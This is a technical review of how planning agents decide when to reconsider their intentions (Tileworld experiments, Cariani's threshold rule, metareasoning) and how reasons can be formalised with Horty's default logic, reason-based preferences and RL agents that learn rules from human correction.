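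Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agent might adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. The first adjustment seems much easier than the second, because an agent knows when it has deliberated for nothing but may never find out what it would have gained from an option it ignored.

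### A points threshold in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing settings like these. The agent moves up, down, left and right on a square grid and has to go round obstacles. Each hole in the grid is a group of neighbouring squares worth a certain number of points, which the agent earns by pushing a tile into every square of the hole. The hole and its tiles then disappear. New holes appear at random, so a better target may turn up while the agent is heading for another. The grid represents an office in which a robot delivers messages.

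Pollack and Ringuette's agent uses the IRMA loop and intends to fill one hole at a time. In the simpler version of deliberation, it picks the hole worth the most points. In the other, it calculates a "likely value" for each hole *h*:

LV(*h*) = score(*h*) / (dist(*a*, *h*) + Σ 2 × dist(*h*, *tᵢ*))

Here dist(*a*, *h*) is the agent's distance from the hole, and the sum covers the tiles *tᵢ* needed to fill it. The tile distances count double because the agent has to walk out to each tile and push it back.

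Suppose one hole is worth 2 points, is four steps away and needs one tile, which is one step from the hole. Another is worth 5 points, is six steps away and needs three tiles, which are two, three and four steps from the hole. Their likely values are 2/(4 + 2) = 0.33 and 5/(6 + 18) = 0.21. The simpler agent goes for the 5-point hole, while the agent that uses likely values goes for the 2-point hole.

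The filter override ignores all these distances. It lets a new hole into deliberation if

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > *v*

where *v* is a whole number set by the designer. A high *v* makes the agent hard to distract, and a negative one lets it consider holes worth less than its target. If *v* is minus infinity, the override lets everything through and the agent deliberates about every option. With *v* set at 2, an agent on its way to the 2-point hole would stop to think if the 5-point hole appeared, since the difference is 3. It would then work out the likely values and carry on as before, having gained nothing from the interruption.

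The filter may be redundant in this world because calculating a likely value takes only a few additions and a division. Pollack and Ringuette conceded that a filter may be redundant when deliberation is very simple.

Cariani objects that the points test is too closely tied to one task. He imagines an agent that has 99 points and wants to reach 100 as soon as possible. It is heading for a 5-point hole when a 1-point hole appears nearby. Filling the new hole would finish the task sooner, but it is worth four points less than the current one, so the test would exclude it at any positive threshold. Even an agent that wants as many points as possible might do well to fill the small hole on its way to the large one.

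### Reconsidering at fixed intervals

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) took a simpler approach in their own version of Tileworld, which Cariani describes. Their agents deliberate from scratch after a fixed number of clock ticks, regardless of what has happened since they last deliberated. A cautious agent does this at every tick, a bold agent only when it has finished what it was doing, and a third kind at intervals in between. (Cariani would rather call the bold agent stubborn, since someone who often changes plans might also count as bold.) Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reopening decisions, while cautious agents did better when it changed very fast.

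In their 2001 conference paper *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge measured when one policy starts to outperform the other. Their agent moved around a 20 by 20 grid with no tiles to push. It could move diagonally and earned 10 points for each hole it reached. A hole lasted between 240 and 960 time steps, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 steps. They did 25 runs of 15,000 steps each. They varied how fast the world changed, on a scale from 1 to 80, and how long planning took (0, 1, 2 or 4 steps). They measured success as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

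When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a speed of about 28, and the cautious agent did better at higher speeds. The bold agent's lead at lower speeds is a little puzzling, because it could not have come from saving planning time. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that it is better to stick with a plan if the world is unlikely to change, but this does not explain how replanning that takes no time could do harm.

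Slow planning hurt the cautious agent most. If a plan takes four steps to make and the agent replans after every move, it spends only one step in five moving. The best interval between plans therefore depends on how fast the world changes and how long planning takes, and a designer who fixes the interval in advance has to know both.

In *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2015), O'Ceallaigh and Ruml describe an agent that can start moving before it has a complete plan, so it must decide each time how many actions of its partial plan to commit to. It may also be able to stay where it is and think for longer. They report that making these choices carefully shortened the total time to reach the goal in several benchmark problems.

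Cariani objects to reconsidering at fixed intervals because the mere passage of time is a poor reason to think again. An agent on its way to a 7-point hole should ignore a new 2-point hole but perhaps consider a 9-point one, and a timer treats the two alike. The objection seems right when the designer knows which changes matter. But a timer eventually catches changes the designer never thought of, so it might be a sensible backup.

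All these experiments also involve only one agent. Nobody in Tileworld relies on the agent to fill a particular hole, so it loses only time by changing its mind. If someone were waiting for the household robot outside a shop, a policy that did well in Tileworld might make it change its mind too often.

### Treating deliberation as an action

An agent could also choose its level of commitment as it goes along. Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, and here it means deciding whether to deliberate. Schut and Wooldridge took their model from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as one more action with costs and benefits. The agent always has a default action, which in this case is the next step of its current plan. It compares this with stopping to deliberate:

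value of deliberating = estimated gain from a better next action − cost of the time taken

If the value of deliberating is positive, the agent deliberates; otherwise it takes the next step. Calculating this value exactly would require the agent to know what deliberation would lead to, so it has to use estimates. It also considers only one round of deliberation at a time, assuming that each leads directly to an action.

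In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge reduce this to a comparison of two distances. The agent keeps going if

distance to its intended hole < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes

and otherwise deliberates. The new holes are those that have appeared since it last deliberated. The agent estimates their number from the rate at which holes appear, which it knows from the start.

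On a 20 by 20 grid with diagonal moves, the average distance to a square is about 13 from a corner and about 7 from the middle. Suppose the agent is five steps from its hole and expects that two new ones have appeared. It halves the average distance and compares the result with 5. In the corner the result is 6.5, so it keeps going. In the middle the result is 3.5, so it deliberates, since a new hole is more likely to be close by.

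When planning carried no penalty, this adaptive agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agent at every speed. When the penalty was high, it scored close to the bold agent but made far fewer moves, so Schut and Wooldridge conclude that it still outperformed the bold agent once the number of moves was taken into account. That conclusion matters more for a battery-powered robot than for an agent that uses little or no energy to move.

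Schut and Wooldridge also measured how committed the adaptive agent was. If a plan has *n* actions and the agent carries out *k* of them before planning again, its commitment is (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). This is always 0 for the cautious agent and 1 for the bold one. The adaptive agent became less committed as the world sped up, as expected, but also as planning took longer. The second result is odd, because slower planning would seem to be a reason to plan less often. They explain that more happens while the agent is planning, so it needs to plan again sooner. But their Tileworld rule leaves out planning time, although the general model subtracts it. A slow planner will tend to count more new holes, and so deliberate again sooner, whether or not this is worth the time.

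Cariani discusses the same rule in a 2004 article by Schut, Wooldridge and Simon Parsons. He doubts that the two distances are good estimates of how desirable it is to continue or to deliberate. The rule ignores how much the holes are worth and how close the new ones actually are. The 2001 experiment could not have shown the effect of ignoring the holes' worth, because every hole in it was worth 10 points. What matters may also change during a run, as it does for an agent that needs only one more point. Cariani has similar worries about the article's second model, which is based on Markov decision processes in which the agent sees the state only imperfectly.

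He also doubts that the rule is metareasoning in any interesting sense. The agent runs a simple test on its surroundings, and one can describe the test fully without mentioning reasoning about reasoning. In a looser sense, any procedure for deciding when to deliberate counts as metareasoning, but calling it that doesn't help a designer work out how the procedure should work. This objection is mostly about the label, which doesn't affect the adaptive agent's scores. The objection about generality is more serious, because a designer would need to find a new pair of estimates for every task.

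Van Zee and Icard (2015) frame the problem more generally, as a Markov decision process that changes over time. At each moment, the agent either acts on its existing policy or stops to compute a new one that is optimal for the world as it currently stands. The task is to learn which strategy for choosing between thinking and acting works best in each kind of environment. They also tested their strategies in Tileworld, with obstacles and moves in four directions. Their agent is committed only in that it keeps following a policy that may be out of date. It has no separate intention to fill a particular hole.

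This raises the question of whether an agent that can compute whole policies needs intentions at all. Simari and Parsons (2004) found that on small Tileworld grids even an approximate solution to the Markov decision process did better than an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (2006), they showed how to translate intentions into policies and back. Agents with intentions did worse wherever a computer could solve the full problem, but they could also handle problems too large to solve in full. This is what Bratman's argument from limited computation would predict.

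### Cariani's known determinants

Cariani wants a test that works for any task, takes almost no computation and is precise enough to program. He starts with the points threshold. The obvious generalisation replaces points with overall desirability, so that the agent reconsiders when a new option is sufficiently more desirable than the current one. This would handle the agent with 99 points, which wants the 1-point hole more than the 5-point hole.

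One problem with this version is that desirability has no natural unit, so a difference of 20 means nothing without a scale, just as a difference of 20 degrees could be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The designer can easily fix this by setting the threshold relative to a particular scale. A more serious problem is that an agent usually has to deliberate to find out how desirable an option is, so the test takes about as much effort as the deliberation it was meant to save.

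Cariani's solution is to look at the things that make an option desirable, which he calls determinants. In Tileworld they include a hole's points and its distance. The override uses only *known* determinants, meaning those that the agent knows already or can estimate reliably at very little cost. A new option *o* triggers the override if, for at least one known determinant *dᵢ*,

*dᵢ*(*o*) − *dᵢ*(current option) > *τᵢ*

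where *τᵢ* is the threshold for that determinant. An agent can have a low threshold for points and a high one for distance, or the reverse.

The "current option" is the option the agent has already chosen in answer to the same question. Cariani treats a question as a set of mutually exclusive options. If the agent's plans don't answer the question, the agent sets the new option aside, because it will consider the question in ordinary deliberation when the question becomes relevant.

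Suppose the agent is heading for a 5-point hole when a 7-point hole appears. Both are answers to the question of which hole to fill, and the new one is worth 2 points more. If the threshold for points is 1, the agent reconsiders. If it is 3, the agent carries on, unless the new hole is sufficiently better in some other way. For example, if the old hole is six steps away and the new one is one step away, the new hole is five steps closer, so a distance threshold of 4 would trigger the override even with the points threshold at 3. In either case, reconsidering means only that the agent deliberates again, and it may still decide to fill the 5-point hole.

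Now suppose the agent can see a hole's point value only from within five steps. The value of a more distant hole still affects how desirable that hole is, but it cannot trigger the override because the agent does not know it. Cariani thinks this is the right result because an agent should not have to investigate an option just to find out whether to consider it.

The determinants do not have to play any part in the agent's deliberation. An agent might deliberate with a complicated utility function and keep a rough model of that function for the override. Cariani takes the idea from explainable AI, where a second program gives users an approximate account of what influenced an opaque one. Critics object that such accounts do not really explain the opaque program, but that matters less here, since the override already has to make some mistakes. If the rough model leaves out something important,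 however, the agent will keep missing the same kind of opportunity.

The proposal also fits Bratman's view that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider. They have habits of noticing some things and ignoring others, and a failure to reconsider is reasonable if it comes from habits that are reasonable to have. We can judge these habits by their consequences. In his 1992 article, Bratman prefers a restricted form of this approach for reflective agents like us, but conjectures that an unrestricted form may be better for designing artificial planners. The Tileworld experiments compare policies in much this way, by how well an agent does with them over thousands of steps.

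### Problems with the rule

The points threshold is the special case of Cariani's rule where points are the only determinant. The general rule handles the neighbour on the stairs well, because the robot can see at a glance that someone may be hurt, and a suitable threshold for people's safety would make it stop for a fall but not for a dropped bag. This depends on how the designer divides up the questions. Helping the neighbour is an answer to "what should I do at two o'clock?" but not to "which shop should I go to?", and if the robot's plans answer only the second question, the rule doesn't cover that option.

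The rule can also trigger deliberation too often. A large gain on any one determinant is enough, however bad the option is otherwise, so a 9-point hole on the far side of the grid will interrupt an agent that is one step from a 5-point hole. This happens more often as the number of determinants grows. If an agent has ten, and each has an independent 5% chance of being triggered by a typical new option, about 40% of new options will lead to deliberation. The rule also misses options that are slightly better in every way. With both thresholds at 3, a hole that is worth two points more and is two steps closer will not trigger deliberation, although the agent would be better off going there.

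The rule handles bad news about the current plan less well. Suppose the household robot's known determinants are the value of dinner for its guests and its own free time. Shopping at 2pm scores 10 for dinner and 0 for free time, and staying at home scores 0 and 1. When the guests cancel, shopping drops to 0 for dinner. Staying at home is now the better option, but it only ties with shopping on dinner, and its lead on free time is still 1. With positive thresholds, the rule therefore gives the same answer after the cancellation as it did that morning.

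Cariani himself counts this kind of news as a reason to reconsider, as when someone learns that a musical has been postponed. He could deal with it by adding another determinant, such as not wasting food, much as he does for the agent with 99 points, where he makes reaching 100 a separate determinant. But a designer who can add a determinant after every failure will never find a case that the rule gets wrong, and each addition makes the override slower and easier to trigger. A simpler remedy would be a second test that is triggered when the current option loses much of its value, whether or not another option has gained any.

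A further difficulty is that the thresholds in Cariani's rule don't account for how quickly the world changes or how long planning takes. The experiments in Tileworld suggest that an agent should reconsider more readily when the world changes quickly, and the cautious agent's losses show how much frequent replanning can hurt performance when planning is slow. Cariani mentions in a footnote that thresholds could vary with the time or the context, but does not develop the idea. An agent could borrow the suggestion that Bratman and colleagues made in 1988 and adjust its thresholds based on experience.

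Cariani had run no simulations when he published the account in 2024, and he said that comparing it with the alternatives, in Tileworld and elsewhere, was urgent. No such comparison seems to have appeared since. An obvious experiment would be to give holes different values, vary how fast the world changes and how long planning takes, and run his rule against the points threshold and the adaptive agent. Until someone does this, his case rests on the weaknesses of the other tests, and it is quite possible that a cruder rule with well-chosen settings would score higher.

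### Learning when to stop and think

Recent work on metareasoning has moved towards learning the test for reconsideration from experience. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) considers a robot crossing a radioactive area. The robot absorbs radiation while it stands still and plans, so it should plan in the safer places and move through the dangerous ones without stopping. An underwater vehicle that relies on a remote computer for its plans has a different version of the problem, because it can plan only at the surface.

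They describe the choice between planning and acting as a Markov decision process in its own right. Its state combines the state of the world with the state of the planner, including everything the planner has worked out so far. At each step the agent can run the planner for a little longer or take the action given by its current policy. Planning incurs the same penalty as waiting in that place, and the agent tries to reach its goal with the lowest expected total penalty. It can also change the planner's settings to control how it plans.

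Solving this larger problem exactly would take far more computation than it saved. Budd and colleagues replace the full state of the planner with a few summary features, such as the size of its search tree, and train a neural network on many sample problems. Most of the computation is then done before the agent sets out, and consulting the network while acting takes little more. In two families of test problems, the method outperformed existing fixed and adaptive controllers that interleave planning with acting, as well as a leading method that does all its planning before acting.

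The trained network can look further ahead than the model Schut and Wooldridge used, which considers only the next round of deliberation. A robot using their model could detect that planning is risky where it stands, but could not predict that it will reach a safe place to plan in three more steps. Budd and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier method for controlling planning under uncertainty.

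The drawback is that the agent needs training on problems like the ones it will meet, and its planner needs an accurate model of the world. Cariani's rule needs neither, so it may still be useful to an agent in unfamiliar surroundings. It is also easier to inspect. If the household robot ignored a fallen neighbour, its owner could look up the threshold for people's safety and lower it, whereas a trained network has no single number to change.

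## How reasons can be written down formally

A threshold for people's safety can make the household robot stop on the stairs, but it does not record why a fall matters or whether it matters more than dinner. It also doesn't let the robot work out that it no longer needs to respond to the fall because a paramedic is already with the neighbour. To change its commitments for reasons, and not just because a threshold was crossed, an agent needs a record of what counts for and against each option, a way to decide which consideration takes priority, and a way for one consideration to cancel another.

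Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are considerations that move the agent. The neighbour's injury is a normative reason for a robot to stop, even if the robot steps round her. Nair and Horty (2014) point out in *The Logic of Reasons* that neither standard logic nor decision theory uses the concept of a reason.

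Many moral philosophers think of reasons as having weights, so that what you ought to do depends on which side has more weight. Suppose you have promised to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you find your friend Max drowning in a canal. You ought to rescue Max because the reason to rescue him is weightier than the reason to keep your promise. Nair and Horty accept this but argue that weighing is not enough. You need to weigh the options only if you can't do both, and your belief that you can't may itself rest on reasons, for example about the available transport. You have to settle whether you can do both before you weigh the options. Otherwise you might decide that you ought to do both and infer that you must be able to, since nobody ought to do the impossible.

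Their other argument is that a reason can be defeated without being outweighed. If Eric tells you Tweety is a bird, you have a reason to believe it. If Rachael then tells you that Eric cannot tell birds from other objects, you lose that reason, although nobody has given you any reason to think Tweety is not a bird. The philosopher John Pollock called this undercutting a reason, and distinguished it from rebutting one with a stronger reason for the opposite conclusion.

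### Horty's default theories

John Horty, in *Reasons as Defaults*, represents reasons using default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980 for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. A default rule supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. A default theory has three parts:

- *W*, a set of facts.
- *D*, a set of default rules of the form X → Y. When X holds, it is a reason for Y.
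- <, a priority order on the rules. δ < δ′ means that δ′ has priority over δ. Some pairs of rules may have no ranking.

A scenario *S* is any set of rules from *D* that the agent might accept, and Conc(*S*) is the set of their conclusions. Most scenarios are poor choices. To pick out the good ones, Horty defines four properties that a rule X → Y can have relative to a scenario, where ⊢ means "logically implies":

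- Triggered: *W* ∪ Conc(*S*) ⊢ X. The facts and the conclusions accepted so far imply the rule's premise.
- Conflicted: *W* ∪ Conc(*S*) ⊢ ¬Y. They imply that the rule's conclusion is false.
- Defeated: some triggered rule δ′ has priority over this one, and *W* ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Y.
- Binding: the rule is triggered, and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. An agent that accepts a proper scenario accepts every rule it has good reason to accept, given the others, and no more. (This version has a loophole, since a rule of the form X → X could trigger itself. A full definition also has to require that every chain of rules starts from the facts.)

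When there is only one proper scenario, the agent ought to do whatever follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions. Taken literally, this rule also implies that Max ought to be drowning, because that is one of the facts. It therefore makes sense to apply the rule only to actions.

### Emma, Max and the canal

The facts are that you promised to meet Emma, that Max is drowning, and that you can't both meet Emma and rescue Max. There are two rules, and δ₁ < δ₂:

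- δ₁: you promised → meet Emma
- δ₂: Max is drowning → rescue Max

The facts trigger both rules in every scenario, so the outcome depends on conflict and defeat.

| Scenario | What happens to the rules | Binding rules | Proper? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither rule | δ₂ defeats δ₁ | δ₂ | No |
| δ₁ only | δ₂ defeats δ₁, and meeting Emma conflicts with δ₂ | None | No |
| δ₂ only | δ₂ defeats δ₁, and nothing stands against δ₂ | δ₂ | Yes |
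| Both rules | Their conclusions contradict the facts, so both are conflicted | None | No |

The only proper scenario contains the rescue rule alone. You ought to rescue Max, so you ought not to meet Emma for lunch, though no rule counts directly against meeting her.

If neither rule had priority, the second and third scenarios in the table would both be proper. Horty develops two logics for such conflicts. In one, you ought to do whatever follows from at least one proper scenario, so you ought to meet Emma and you ought to rescue Max. In the other, you ought to do only what follows from every proper scenario, so your only obligation is to either meet Emma or rescue Max.

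Keeping the scenarios apart also prevents absurd conclusions. Nair and Horty imagine that you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. If you ought to meet him, it seems to follow that you ought to meet him or throw him into a canal. Combined with the duty not to meet him, this implies that you ought to throw him into a canal. Horty's logic avoids this conclusion because the two duties belong to different proper scenarios and so are not combined. Compatible duties do combine, as they should. In another of their examples, the law requires Smith to join the military or perform alternative service, and her religion requires her not to join the military. Both rules belong to one proper scenario, so she ought to perform alternative service.

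Rules can also form chains. Suppose the household robot has the rules "guests are coming → cook dinner" and "cook dinner → buy ingredients". While the guests are coming, the first rule's conclusion triggers the second. If they cancel, neither rule is triggered, so the robot drops both the dinner and the shopping. Cariani's determinants miss this cancellation because no rival option has gained anything. A default theory handles it because it records the reason for shopping.

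A default theory has no built-in resistance to change. It determines what the agent ought to do from the current facts and rules, and an earlier decision has no effect unless somebody adds a rule about it. An agent that recomputed its proper scenarios whenever a fact changed would be as restless as the cautious agents in Tileworld. It could also be slow. The simplest method tests every scenario, and the number of scenarios doubles with each new rule, so twenty rules give about a million. A robot with many reasons would still need a quick test for when to consult them.

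### Reasons about other reasons

So far the priority order has been fixed, but in Horty's fuller theory an agent works out the priorities by default reasoning too. Each rule gets a name, so that the conclusions of other rules can refer to it. The ranking in a scenario then follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions.

Suppose a lifeguard has already reached Max and is towing him to the bank. Max is still in danger, so you still have some reason to jump in, but now you should probably go to lunch. Two more rules produce this result:

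- δ₃: a life is at risk → δ₂ has priority over δ₁
- δ₄: a lifeguard has the person in hand → δ₁ has priority over δ₂

Before the lifeguard arrives, δ₃ applies but δ₄ does not, so you ought to rescue Max as before. Afterwards, δ₃ and δ₄ are both triggered and contradict each other. If δ₄ has priority over δ₃, the only proper scenario contains δ₄ and δ₁, so you ought to meet Emma. Another rule could supply that priority, but it might need a ranking in turn, so someone eventually has to write a priority down as a fact.

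Now suppose that Max is safe at home and Emma sends a message releasing you from your promise. Her message gives you no reason to stay away from the restaurant. It just stops the promise from being a reason to go. A default theory can represent this with a rule that takes another rule out of consideration:

- δ₅: Emma has released you → exclude δ₁

An excluded rule cannot be triggered, whatever its priority. Once δ₁ is excluded, nothing follows about whether you should go to lunch, so you may go or not.

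The philosopher Joseph Raz called a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason. Suppose the household tells the robot to ignore prices tonight. This does not favour the expensive tomatoes. It means only that "these are cheaper" no longer supports the cheap ones, which may still win because they are riper. Bratman's compatibility filter is blunter, since it removes whole options. (Whether an intention can itself be a reason, exclusionary or otherwise, is a further question.)

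The difference between an outranked reason and an excluded one matters after the decision too. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, discuss a similar case, in which you can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise still counts, which helps explain why you feel you should apologise to your friend. If your friend had released you from the promise, you would have nothing to apologise for. An agent that stored only its final verdicts could not tell these two cases apart.

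### Preferences that follow from reasons

Economists usually start from an agent's preferences and take them as given. In the standard theory, an agent can change its mind about an action when it learns more about the likely results, but its preferences among fully described outcomes stay the same. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, argue that even these preferences depend on the agent's motivating reasons and can change when the reasons do. They restate the theory in terms of the properties of the alternatives in a companion paper, Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*

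Let *M* be the set of properties that the agent currently cares about. Dietrich and List call this its motivational state. Write *x* ≽_M *y* if the agent in state *M* likes *x* at least as much as *y*. A weighing relation, ≥, ranks sets of properties against each other. Preferences are reason-based if a single weighing relation yields them in every state:

*x* ≽_M *y* if and only if {properties in *M* that *x* has} ≥ {properties in *M* that *y* has}

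The theory rests on two axioms:

1. If *x* and *y* have the same properties among those in *M*, the agent in state *M* is indifferent between them.
2. If *M* expands to *M*′, and neither *x* nor *y* has any of the added properties, the agent's preference between *x* and *y* does not change.

Their theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when they are reason-based. It is easy to check that reason-based preferences satisfy the axioms. The converse has a short proof if the overlap of any two possible motivational states is also a possible state. Suppose that *x* and *y* have the same relevant properties in state *M* as *x*′ and *y*′ have in state *M*′. Shrinking each state to the overlap removes only properties that neither of its two options has, so by axiom 2 no preference between them changes. In the overlap, *x* has the same properties as *x*′, and *y* the same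 as *y*′, so by axiom 1 the agent is indifferent between *x* and *x*′ and between *y* and *y*′. An agent that prefers *x* to *y* in *M* must therefore prefer *x*′ to *y*′ in *M*′. Its preferences depend only on the options' sets of relevant properties, so a single relation can rank those sets.

In Dietrich and List's example, someone chooses between a healthy cake that isn't sweet and a sweet cake that isn't healthy. Her weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. If she cares about both properties, she takes the healthy cake, because "healthy" ranks above "sweet". If she cares only about sweetness, she takes the sweet one, because "sweet" ranks above neither. Her preference reverses because health has dropped out of her motivational state, although she has learned nothing new about either cake and her weighing relation has not changed. The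 change can also go the other way, as when someone who has had gallstones starts choosing food for its healthiness instead of its rich taste.

This matters for commitment because a change of preference is not always a good reason to reconsider. Suppose she decided on the healthy cake this morning, but her preference changes at the counter because health slips her mind. She has no new information that bears on the decision, yet an agent that reconsidered whenever its preferences changed would reopen it. Reconsidering only in response to new information would avoid this, but it would be wrong if this morning's decision had left out something important that she knew all along.

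Dietrich and List leave the question of what belongs in *M* to psychology. They mention Richard Titmuss's suggestion that paying blood donors draws attention away from the good that donation does. They also consider the objection that a theory with so much freedom could fit any behaviour. It could if one were free to choose *M* after the event, but with independent evidence of what someone cares about, axiom 2 makes a prediction that can fail. For example, a person who starts to think about health might well switch from a large unhealthy cake to a small one. Axiom 2 rules out this switch because neither cake is healthy, unless smallness is treated as a separate property that became important at the same time.

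### Ranking rules or weighing combinations

Horty's priorities compare one rule with another, while Dietrich and List's weighing relation compares whole sets of considerations. Suppose Max has dropped his hat in the canal, and you rank retrieving it slightly above keeping a lunch date with Emma. But lunch is also your only chance to return her keys, and she needs your advice about a job. If the hat rule has priority over each of the three rules in favour of lunch, it defeats them all, because Horty's definition never adds them up. The designer could write a further rule with all three considerations in its premise and give it priority over the hat rule, but would need such a rule for every combination that matters. A weighing relation ranks the combinations directly, but ten properties make 1,024 combinations to rank.

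A simpler method is to give each reason a numerical strength and add up the strengths. Leitgeb does this for reasons to believe something in *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons*, summing the strengths of reasons that do not overlap. Addition works less well when reasons affect each other. In one of Nair and Horty's examples, Eric and Susan are looking at Tweety from a distance and disagree about whether he is a bird. Learning that Susan has particularly good eyesight strengthens the reason her statement provides, but it is not a separate reason for her conclusion.

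Horty's theory also differs from Dietrich and List's in what can change. In Horty's theory the priorities can change, and the agent can have a reason for changing them, such as the arrival of a lifeguard. In Dietrich and List's the weighing relation stays fixed and the motivational state changes. Their theory can still allow for context by ranking "rescuing someone" above keeping a promise and "rescuing someone who already has a lifeguard" below it. It can also drop a consideration entirely by removing it from *M*, but it can't represent a reason for dropping one, such as Emma's message. Horty's rules seem the better record for a robot that has to explain to its owner why it ignored something, while Dietrich and List's theory seems the better tool for predicting what people will choose when their attention shifts.

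### Agents that learn their reasons from correction

Both theories leave open where an agent would get its reasons. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, proposed that an agent could learn Horty's default rules from people who correct its behaviour. They add the rules to reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the water, and people in the water, who will drown without help. It starts with no rules and repeats four steps:

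1. It notes the morally relevant facts and works out which duties it cannot fulfil together with its next move.
2. It finds the proper scenarios, and picks one at random if there are several.
3. It rules out every move that does not fit the duties in that scenario, and chooses among the rest by expected reward.
4. If a "moral judge" objects that it should have done Y because of X, it adds the rule X → Y and gives it priority over all the rules in the scenario it acted on.

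Suppose the agent has two rules, to wait when someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, but neither has priority. When both situations arise at once, it happens to wait. The judge tells it that it should have carried out the rescue because someone was drowning, and from then on the agent gives the rescue rule priority.

This is an easy way for people to teach the agent, but each correction gives the new rule priority over every other rule in the scenario, including rules that had nothing to do with the mistake. If two judges disagree, the agent may end up ranking each of two rules above the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

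They reported no experiments. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built the first working version and tested it on a seven-by-seven grid. One neural network learned to deliver packages, another to rescue people, and another to predict which moves would push someone off the bridge. When the agent has a duty to rescue, the rescue network takes control, while a duty not to push only blocks dangerous moves. After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both rules and the judge's ranking, which put rescue first. Dargasz compared it with an agent that had no rules and was trained on a single reward, with the moral part weighted heavily enough to make moral behaviour the best policy.

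| Over 1,000 test episodes | Agent with reasons | Agent trained on reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent with reasons pushed someone in exactly the 44 episodes in which its duties conflicted, as its ranking required. The other agent had discovered that it could let the person on the bridge move on and still reach the swimmer in time. It had also learned where people fell in, and waited there for them. (The agent with reasons often finished its delivery before anyone fell, which is why it had fewer people to rescue.)

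The agent trained on reward behaved better on these figures. Dargasz replies that it had exploited quirks of one simulated world, where people always fell in at the same spot and took the same time to drown. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot, the reward-trained agent made only 61 rescues in 791 episodes with someone in the water, which supports this explanation. But the agent with reasons made only 99 in 396, because its rescue network had also learned the old location. It was easier to repair, because Dargasz could retrain that network alone, whereas the other agent needed a new reward weight and complete retraining. On a larger map, the program that calculates the weight had not finished after two hours. A reward-trained agent that had been trained in more varied worlds might have coped better, but Dargasz did not test one.

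Ranking rules without regard to probabilities also has a drawback. In another test, every episode began with the conflict, and a collision had a 50% chance of knocking the person on the bridge into the water. When a swimmer had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent rescued 761 people in 1,000 episodes and pushed 456. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it rescued only 413 and pushed 450. It kept rushing across the bridge because its rules did not account for how likely a rescue was to succeed. Dargasz acknowledges this limitation. The judge in these experiments was a program with the right rules and ranking built in, so the results show that the agent can copy a set of reasons, but not whether human judges would teach it a good one.

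Knoks and Slavkovik give a more basic argument against relying on a single reward. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, and they are of different kinds, such as promises and harms. A single number does not show this. They prefer systems with a separate reward for each value, but object to ranking the values in a fixed order, because what matters more in one situation may matter less in another. The same objection applies to Dargasz's agent, which uses fixed priorities. Horty's theory already addresses this with rules that set the priorities case by case, but the agent would have to learn those rules too.

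In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to other kinds of agent. Their example is a therapy assistant built on a language model, with a rule to protect private information. When a patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself, the rule stops the assistant from telling anyone where he is. A human adviser objects, and the assistant learns a rule to report foreseeable harm, which takes priority over privacy. Then a patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The assistant also has a rule to follow patients' wishes, and neither that rule nor the duty to report has priority over the other. Jahn and colleagues leave the choice to the underlying model, which can estimate how great the danger is. This is reasonable as engineering, but it means that the explicit reasons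 don't settle the hardest case, and a system that nobody can easily inspect makes the decision. Jahn and colleagues have not yet carried out a full evaluation.

### Acting in line with a reason and acting because of it

An agent can do what a reason supports without acting for that reason. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of donating to Doctors Without Borders. Someone who donates because people are dying responds correctly to the situation, while someone who makes the same donation to look good does not. The household robot, too, might stop on the stairs because the neighbour is hurt or because she is blocking the way to the shop. If she had fallen a little to one side, leaving the way clear, the robot would have stopped only if its reason was that she was hurt.

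Baum and colleagues distinguish actions supported by the reasons an agent *has* from actions supported by the reasons there *are*. An agent that has never learned the rescue rule can leave a swimmer to drown and still act in accordance with all the reasons it has. The distinction does not cover motivation, since an action can have both kinds of support even if the agent does it for some other reason.

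When someone falls in, the rescue rule in Dargasz's agent switches control to another network, and the agent turns round because of the rule. The duty not to push, by contrast, often changes nothing, because the delivery network would have made a safe move anyway. In those cases the agent acts in line with its reason, but not because of it.

An agent can also have the right reason and fail to act on it. In one experiment, Dargasz trained the agent in a world with two bridges, where somebody always stood on the left one, and then moved that person to the right one. The network that predicts collisions had never been trained with anyone there and classified the crossing as safe. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent pushed the person off 438 times and detected no conflict between its duties. Dargasz could not find the fault by examining the rules alone and had to examine the network that turned them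 into moves.

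## How to repair a plan after a change

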